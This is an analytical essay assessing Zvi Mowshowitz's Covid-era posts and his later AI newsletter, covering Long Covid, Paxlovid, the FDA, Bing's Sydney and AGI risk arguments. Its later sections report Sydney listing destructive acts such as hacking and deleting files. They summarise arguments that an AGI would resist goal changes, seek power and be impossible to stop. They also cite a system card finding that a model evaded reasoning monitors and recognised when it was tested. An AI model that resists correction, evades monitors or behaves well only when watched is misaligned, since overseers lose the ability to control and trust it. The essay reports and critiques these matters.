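Mowshowitz wrote in *Covid 9/2 Long Covid Analysis*, in September 2021, that Long Covid was worth some effort to avoid but was less severe and less common than some reports suggested. He set out his full argument in *The Long Long Covid Post* in early 2022. He estimated that a healthy, non-elderly person had about a 0.2% chance of serious, life-changing Long Covid from an Omicron infection. He concluded that the precautions needed to avoid it did more harm than the illness.

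Most of Mowshowitz's argument was about control groups. A review of 81 studies had found fatigue in 32% of people and cognitive impairment in 22% at least twelve weeks after diagnosis, but many of the studies had no uninfected comparison group. The rates were also similar in hospitalised and non-hospitalised patients, and did not fall with time. He thought this made sense only if Covid was not causing most of the symptoms.

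A Norwegian study was harder to dismiss because it had controls. Fatigue was 6.4 percentage points more common among people who had had a mild infection about a year earlier. Mowshowitz replied that such a large effect should be visible everywhere in a country where half the population had been infected, and he looked for it in disability claims. Americans had filed 16,000 Covid-related claims since December 2020, about 0.8% of all claims over the year. If half the country had been infected, he reasoned, an infection raised a person's chance of claiming by only about 1.6% of its usual level. The check is ingenious but weak, because someone who moves to an easier job may never file a claim, and the newspaper article that supplied the figure also reported that officials were reluctant to approve such claims.

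British survey figures in the same post suggest a higher risk than his 1 in 500. In January 2022 about 2.06% of the population reported having Long Covid, and by one count about 18% of sufferers who had not been in hospital said it limited their activities a lot. Together these imply about 0.37% of the population, or as much as 0.74% of those infected if only half had caught the virus. The figures include earlier variants and people who were already unwell, so they don't disprove his figure, but they suggest it was optimistic.

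In Marginal Revolution's *TheZvi on Long Covid* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen recommended Mowshowitz's post on long Covid, whether or not readers agreed with every point, because Mowshowitz had enough context to reason across several fields. At the end of 2022, Mowshowitz stood by his conclusions and was slightly less worried than before, citing recent studies with better controls. A commenter disagreed, arguing that symptoms such as heart palpitations and trouble standing upright are clear rather than vague, and that reinfections might be worse.

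Your Local Epidemiologist's *Long Covid research roundup* reported that hundreds of thousands of Americans were still living with disabling effects five years after the condition appeared. This fits Mowshowitz's estimate of 1 in 500, which would be 400,000 people if 200 million were infected. The remaining dispute is largely about how much precaution such a risk justifies. One reader understood Mowshowitz to mean that he would not change his behaviour even if the risk were significantly higher, and observed that people who find precautions less burdensome still have reason to follow the research.

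### Paxlovid

Mowshowitz's support for the antiviral drug Paxlovid has fared worse. On 16 February 2023 he wrote that it was great and that doctors should use it more often. After reading a call to raise vaccination rates, he thought making treatments available was far more promising. To his credit, he ridiculed a favourable study in the same post because the treated patients were already doing better on day zero, before the drug could have worked.

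The first large trial, EPIC-HR, enrolled unvaccinated people at high risk. Of those who took the drug within five days of falling ill, 0.8% went to hospital or died, against 6.3% on placebo. The second, EPIC-SR, covered vaccinated people with a risk factor and unvaccinated people without one. Pfizer announced in June 2022 that it was closing that trial. *Nirmatrelvir-Ritonavir and COVID-19 Mortality and Hospitalization* recounts that the drug had not relieved symptoms faster and that the 0.9-percentage-point fall in hospitalisation or death was not statistically significant. This was public eight months before Mowshowitz's remark.

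Observational evidence did support him. *Nirmatrelvir plus ritonavir for early COVID-19 and hospitalization* followed 30,322 patients aged 50 and over in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, 87% of them vaccinated. Hospitals admitted 0.66% of those prescribed the drug and 0.96% of the rest. A much larger study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Nirmatrelvir–Ritonavir Against Severe Outcomes of COVID-19 in Taiwan*, estimated that the drug reduced hospitalisation or death by about two-thirds. But the raw rates were 0.6% with the drug and 0.5% without it, so the estimated benefit came entirely from adjusting for differences between the groups.

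Random assignment removes that problem. Butler, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Oral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir for COVID-19 in higher risk outpatients*, reported two trials in adults who were over 50 or had other illnesses, nearly all of them vaccinated. In Britain, 14 of 1,698 people given Paxlovid went to hospital, against 11 of 1,673 given usual care. In Canada, 2 of 343 people given Paxlovid went to hospital, against 4 of 324 given usual care. Nobody died in either trial. The drug seemed to speed recovery, from a median of 21 days to 14 in Britain, although patients knew what they were taking and judged their own recovery.

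The case for using Paxlovid to prevent severe illness has not held up for most vaccinated people, though some evidence supports taking it to feel better sooner. The trials are weaker evidence about the very frail, because the average participant was about 55 and so few were admitted to hospital that the trials could have missed a modest benefit.

### Vaccines and the FDA

In the last weekly Covid post, Mowshowitz showed a chart of deaths from all causes by vaccination status and wrote that "once you were vaccinated, Covid was irrelevant" as far as death was concerned. A reader objected that people who are already dying are less likely to get vaccinated. During a vaccine rollout, this would raise the death rate among the unvaccinated and lower it among the vaccinated even if the vaccine did nothing. The reader did not think this effect explained the whole difference.

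It doesn't explain the part of the chart that Mowshowitz relied on most. Deaths among the unvaccinated rose during the wave of December 2021 and January 2022, long after the rollout, while deaths among the vaccinated barely changed. This is good evidence that vaccines saved many lives, but "irrelevant" is too strong. Covid still accounted for roughly 4% of American deaths that week, and a rise of that size is easy to miss on a chart of total mortality. The absence of deaths in Butler's trials supports him for the middle-aged, but not for the oldest and sickest.

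He criticized the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) most harshly. In his weekly post of 14 July 2022, he complained that a million doses of monkeypox vaccine were sitting in a warehouse while people at risk could not get a shot. European regulators had already inspected the doses, but the FDA insisted on its own inspection, which it had not finished.

The best case for the regulator is that healthy people take vaccines on trust, and one bad batch could damage that trust for years. Hasty authorisation has also gone wrong before. In June 2020 the FDA revoked its emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine for Covid after deciding that the likely benefits no longer outweighed the risks. These are good reasons to check a product that nobody competent has checked, but much weaker reasons to keep doses in storage after a comparable agency has approved them, so Mowshowitz has the better argument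 on this example.

He was less careful when he generalised. In his June 2020 summary, he described most governments as liars with no ability to plan. He also said that a country that cared would have a vaccine within a few months, and added, "We don't, so we won't." The United States authorised its first Covid vaccine that December. He later called Operation Warp Speed, the government programme behind the vaccines, Donald Trump's greatest achievement, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that most governments could not plan.

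### What readers thought of the series

Readers who replied to the last weekly post were mostly grateful. One doubted they would have got through the three years as well without Mowshowitz, and another said the posts had been practically their only source of news. An earlier reader, who called the posts "absurdly helpful", proposed a prize for them, and two others each offered $100 towards it. These are the opinions of people who kept reading, but some of them made specific, sensible changes, such as no longer washing their groceries.

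One reader avoided the posts because they kept provoking him with other people's irrationality, and others also disliked the tone. A European commenter on the June 2020 summary thought its attack on governments was driven by emotion and did not fit countries that had responded proportionately. Another user, Sherrinford, said they trusted the medical claims less because of a plainly false claim about governments. This mattered because the advice about surfaces was sound, and someone put off by the politics might have gone on disinfecting packages.

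LessWrong's moderators featured Mowshowitz's summary as the best account of what had been learned in the past month. One user who thought he was mostly right complained that the summary gave conclusions without the data behind them, and so would convince only people who already trusted him. The user accepted this in an emergency but thought it very harmful in the long run. Mowshowitz replied that he had shown his work in earlier posts and had deliberately included little evidence in this one so that he could cover everything.

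## What the AI posts kept from the Covid posts

Mowshowitz built *AI #1* in much the same way as his Covid post of 16 February 2023, but used his open Bing tabs in place of his Covid Twitter list. The Covid post had a section headed "In Other Covid News", and *AI #1* had one headed "In Other AI News This Week".

In both series, a typical entry is a link or quotation followed by Mowshowitz's verdict. On 16 February he reported that Medicare planned to pay less for drugs with accelerated approval, to push companies to finish their trials, and said this seemed good if it led to more such approvals. In *AI #1* he cited a test in which 7 of Bing's 15 answers about major news stories contained errors, then quoted a proposal that Microsoft hire hundreds of fact-checkers to prepare answers about the news. He called this a non-starter, mainly because a language model composes its answers on request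 and nobody can check them beforehand. He also objected to the cost, and was probably right about that, but his main objection doesn't apply, because the proposal was to bypass the model and give everyone who asked about a story the same vetted answer.

Readers are unlikely to catch a mistake like that. In his review of 2022, Mowshowitz estimated that perhaps a quarter of users click even one link in a giant post. A LessWrong commenter replied that the count must include people who leave after a sentence, so the share could be higher among those who actually read the post. Still, many readers know his sources only through his excerpts and judgments.

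Mowshowitz warned readers of *AI #1* that he was "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else". He expected people who knew more to correct some of it, but he was in too much of a hurry to collect their notes first. He left out most news more than a week old and most technical material, the latter partly because he was not up to speed on it. He also left out constructive proposals for making AI safe unless they bore directly on the week's events, although he devoted a long section to bad arguments about AI risk. This was an odd choice for a post he hoped would be accessible to newcomers.

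### The account of Sydney

Mowshowitz had not yet been able to try the new Bing when he wrote about it. He took many of his examples from a collection on LessWrong, shortened them and added others from news reports. His longest account is of the conversation with the *New York Times* reporter. The reporter asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and what that self might want to do. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which then vanished. When the reporter asked again, this time hypothetically, it produced another list, which included deleting Bing's files and hacking other websites. It gave the names Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee when asked for junior employees on the project.

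Mowshowitz thought the reporter had handled the chatbot much as reporters handle human sources, by pretending to be interested until it gave him a story. He did not treat the chatbot's words as evidence of what it wanted. A program that predicts text will supply a dark side if asked for one. He quoted John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a model can output a threat to kill someone even if nothing in its internal computation represents that person or a plan.

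Mowshowitz relied on a LessWrong comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, to explain why Bing behaved so differently from ChatGPT, and he quoted it at length. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Gwern doubted that Microsoft could have rebuilt that process in the two and a half months since ChatGPT's release. He guessed that Microsoft had instead fine-tuned a version of GPT-4, then unreleased, on sample conversations. This would teach a model to imitate dialogue without penalising it for hostile replies. Once a conversation became strange, each strange reply would make the next more likely, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to normal. Bing could also search the web, so descriptions of Sydney's outbursts could end up in its prompts and encourage more of them.

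Mowshowitz put most of his probability on Gwern's explanation. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing was running on GPT-4, so Gwern was right about the model, though that does not settle how Microsoft had trained it. Mowshowitz acknowledged borrowing the analysis and said the question suited Gwern better than him. He had been able to check more for himself with Covid. Anyone could see that Arizona's case count looked wrong and put in a better number, but Microsoft had not published how it made its chatbot.

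### Usefulness, jobs and extinction

"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for the practical usefulness of current AI tools, and it became the name of a regular section. In *AI #1* he was inclined to think that chat was the future of search, since a chatbot can remember earlier questions and respond to a user's purpose as well as to keywords. Hostile replies would bother him much less than false answers, because he could restart a hostile conversation, but false answers would force him to verify everything. He believed he knew some fairly easy ways to reduce false answers but declined to describe them, because they were worthless if he was wrong, and publishing them would speed up AI and increase the danger if he was right.

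Mowshowitz was optimistic about jobs. He argued that a job is a benefit to the person who needs an income and a cost to everyone who has to pay for the work. Cheap AI lawyers and doctors would mostly help people who can't afford $600 an hour. Unemployment was close to its minimum, and he took this to mean there was plenty of work people would pay for if labour were cheaper. He didn't think it obvious that demand for programmers would fall, because every company he had worked for had more software to write than its engineers could manage. By December 2026 he was less confident about that profession, and in *AI #197* (2026) he summarised the week's section on jobs by saying it might not be a great time to major in computer science.

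The argument about extinction was the largest addition. In *AI #1* he set it out as a list of basic claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's:

1. AGI is physically possible and might arrive soon.
2. An AGI of any design could have any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve itself, keep people from changing its goal, and gain resources and power, because all of these help it succeed. This is instrumental convergence.
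4. By default, then, a sufficiently capable AGI will kill everyone.
5. Preventing this is extremely difficult and has to work the first time, because nobody could stop such a system afterwards.
6. Competition between developers leaves less time to solve the problem, so people who are advancing AI should consider stopping.

The fourth step is the weakest. The orthogonality thesis is only that a dangerous goal is possible, and instrumental convergence applies to systems that plan single-mindedly towards a goal. Neither shows that companies will build such systems and give them the wrong goals. Mowshowitz tried to show this by saying that safe designs are a vanishingly small fraction of possible designs, and he compared building one to hitting the moon with a rocket. But engineers do not choose designs at random, and rockets have reached the moon because people learned to aim them. The argument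 therefore depends on whether anyone can learn to give an AGI the right goals in time. He thought hardly anyone had a plan that could possibly work, but he did not argue for this in detail. He said he lacked the space and skill to justify his view fully, and linked to introductions by Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours and others.

One commenter thought even this was too hopeful. He argued that aligning an AI is impossible because it amounts to solving the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will ever finish. This does not follow, because although no single method can decide the question for every program, people can still prove how a particular program will behave, or write one whose behaviour they can prove.

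Another reader compared *AI #1* with the work of Katelyn Jetelina, the epidemiologist behind Your Local Epidemiologist. He found her Covid posts often reductive and less precise than Mowshowitz's, but said they had brought some rationality to "a mad-house" and changed some minds. He thought AI risk needed somebody like her, because a warning that AI might kill everyone would sound crazy to people worried about the price of eggs. He said he couldn't share Mowshowitz's essays with friends without losing credibility, and suggested starting with harm people had already seen, such as what recommendation algorithms had done to social media.

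Mowshowitz's links to simpler introductions partly address this complaint, but he and the reader also disagreed about strategy. The reader wanted to use familiar harms to introduce the larger danger. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz called racism and inequality in current systems a very real problem, but a different one that was "hijacking" the term AI safety. Keeping the two problems separate makes the argument clearer but gives newcomers fewer familiar starting points. The reader's criticism is fair because accessibility was the first goal Mowshowitz set for the post.

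### Habits of argument

Mowshowitz still dismissed bad arguments bluntly and judged the people who made them. On 16 February 2023, under the heading "Eric Topol and The Obvious Nonsense Paxlovid Study", he attacked the record of Topol, a cardiologist who had shared the study, before explaining what was wrong with it. In *AI #1* he wrote that the investor Marc Andreessen "should know better, and also might be trolling". He said he had seen versions of all the bad arguments many times before, which explains his impatience.

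Mowshowitz did answer some of these arguments properly. The investor Balaji Srinivasan had argued that many AGIs would keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that the first would have a large head start, that there was no reason to expect the others to be about as capable, and that they might cooperate against humanity. He added that even if they did balance one another, people would be living among several uncontrollable systems in an arms race.

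Mowshowitz also kept his distrust of official reassurance. When the World Health Organization dropped a planned investigation into the origins of Covid, he commented, "They are who we thought they were." In *AI #195* (2026), he noted a rise in computer failures that companies insisted were not cyberattacks. The companies blamed overloaded systems and rushed security patches. He added, "All good," but gave no evidence that any of them was lying.

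Mowshowitz had criticised the FDA by looking at what it had to gain, and in *AI #1* he did the same with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he was "most excited about starting a new race", and Mowshowitz thought this explained why the company had released such a clearly unfinished product. He called Elon Musk's decision to help found OpenAI the most damaging bad idea in the history of AI, because Musk had wanted a counterweight to Google but ended up with a race against it. In *AI #45*, from January 2024, he expected AI to make banks' anti-money-laundering work much cheaper because, in his view, much of it exists to satisfy regulators and costs thousands of dollars for every dollar it catches.

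Exponential growth also mattered in both series. In December 2020, Mowshowitz extrapolated the Alpha variant's growth rate over twenty weeks. In *AI #1* he distinguished a soft takeoff, in which AI speeds up the economy over several years while people keep some control, from a hard takeoff, in which a system improves itself beyond human control within days. He had always thought any takeoff would probably be hard. In *AI #45* he complained that the economist Robin Hanson would not accept an exponential trend as evidence about AI's future. Hanson was offering 10-to-1 odds that AI's economic impact in 2024 would not look like the start of a takeover of most of the economy.

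In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz discussed something close to his control system, though he did not use the term or mention the pandemic. He hoped that Bing would serve as a fire alarm, scaring people enough to make them careful while the technology was still weak enough to switch off. He had feared that AI systems would seem obedient until they were too powerful to stop, so that caution would come too late. He also worried that the alarm would lead only to superficial precautions, which would hide later warnings.

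### From one weekly post to several

The AI series has run longer than the weekly Covid posts did. *AI #197* came out on 3 December 2026, a little over 197 weeks after *AI #1*, so Mowshowitz has averaged almost exactly one post a week. The headings settled early. By *AI #45* he had divided mundane utility into a section on what language models could do for people and another on what they couldn't. Both were still there in *AI #197*, as were "They Took Our Jobs", "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" and "In Other AI News".

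As the volume of news grew, Mowshowitz moved more of it into separate posts. In January 2026, in *AI #151*, he announced that Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products, had taken up so much of the news for weeks that they would get their own updates. A month later, in *AI #157*, he said he would have split the post but was too far behind, with reviews of two new models still to write. In *AI #194* (2026), he gave three big stories short sections headed "Briefly on" and covered them fully in their own posts.

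Mowshowitz covers subjects other than AI in a monthly post. He wrote in *Monthly Roundup #48* (2026) that it contained less than usual because he was sorting more strictly and most people he followed had turned their attention to AI.

He also reviews system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's abilities and safety tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) is typical. He followed OpenAI's document section by section, skipping what looked as he expected and putting his comments under OpenAI's claims. He praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. When OpenAI reported that Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, he said this was to be expected, then added, "Still, holy hell."

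His most interesting comment was on a result that looked neutral. OpenAI said its new models had scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz replied that such tests probably become more misleading over time while the challenge increases, so equal scores meant the company was losing ground. He has some basis for this, because OpenAI had also found more signs that Astra could tell when it was being tested. But his argument makes it hard to say what score would be reassuring, since even a higher score on a test that a model can recognise might show only that it has learned to behave well when watched.

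Mowshowitz no longer tries to cover everything about a new model at once. He wrote the system card review before leaving on holiday and waited to judge how useful the models were until people had worked with them for a while. Six days later he published that judgement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), where he concluded that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what a user wanted, and that most people's reactions were negative. By then he was in a better position to judge than he had been with Sydney, because he used these systems himself. In *AI #197* he said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, a competitor's model.

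In February 2026, a LessWrong reader commented on *AI #157* that he found the blog extremely valuable but thought its least valuable part was the responses to models less than a week after their release. He said Mowshowitz had started writing these when a release was a bigger event, and that releases now came closer and closer together. He would not have minded if Mowshowitz wrote fewer of them and relaxed instead of writing something else.

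In *AI #192* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and that this largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents. In *AI #196* (2026), he recommended a podcast he had covered six days before and said that it felt "like so long ago already".

This is far from the short, lasting posts he had resolved to write at the end of 2022. In the same review, he noted that few people return to a post months or years later, and that more durable versions would probably have found fewer readers at the time. That justifies writing for the week, but not writing at such length. Mowshowitz seems to know that his readers have trouble keeping up. In *AI #194* he said he was about to give a talk in Washington on how to follow AI with limited time.

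Most of the evidence about his influence comes from him. In *AI #196* he thanked readers for trusting him to select the news, and said that many people listened to his advice in public and in private and that he had "become trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believed in. He is a recommender for Lightcone Commons, a service for donors who are too busy to choose for themselves. This suggests that some donors take him seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many people read the weekly posts or act on them.

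### Forecasts without a weekly score

The weekly AI posts have no equivalent of the Covid posts' weekly forecasts, partly because no single figure tracks AI as case and death counts tracked Covid. But he could have forecast other numbers, such as OpenAI's revenue. In *AI #45* he reported that it had grown by 20% in two months, to an annual rate of $1.6 billion, and said that this seemed disappointing, if anything, but he did not say what figure he had expected.

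He also passed on a Twitter user's report of a small forecasting exercise about AI. In December 2022 the user, Matt Parlmer, had asked people who worked on or around the models at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for falsifiable predictions of what models would be able to do in six months and in a year. Parlmer said they all overestimated progress by a lot.

Some of Mowshowitz's predictions are clear enough to check. In *AI #1* he expected websites to object that chatbots used their content without sending them visitors, and wrote, "Expect fights. Expect legislation." The *New York Times* sued OpenAI that December, although its complaint was also about the use of its articles as training data. In January 2024 he wrote that government, the public and the AI companies had all responded far better than he expected when he began the series, at least until OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, and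 that progress since the release of GPT-4 had been slower than he expected. He said both had lowered his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe over 2023, but he gave neither the old figure nor the new one.

Prediction markets filled part of the gap. For *AI #45*, Mowshowitz experimented with markets on the forecasting site Manifold for many of other people's predictions for 2024. One was that most well-educated people would come to believe that, within ten years, AI would be better at intellectual work than 99% of humans. He also asked Hanson for terms, and Hanson suggested the combined market value of AI firms, which Mowshowitz did not know how to measure. But a market gives the crowd's probability rather than the judgement of the person who set it up. Mowshowitz also hoped to publish a graded review of his own predictions for 2023, but said that most of them were not about AI.

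Mowshowitz's wording on the most important question, how soon advanced AI might arrive, has barely changed. In February 2023 he wrote that AGI "could arrive remarkably soon. It also might not." In *AI #195*, in November 2026, he wrote that if trends continued, we might have superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of overthrowing governments, within a year. He then added, "We also might not," so this statement, like the earlier one, can't turn out to be wrong.

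The forecasts in Mowshowitz's posts that month came from other people. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he collected forecasts that people had revised after the evaluation group METR reported that AI research was accelerating. Two days later, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he reported that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz told readers that Christiano's content was more important than his own commentary, and that they should consider going to the original.
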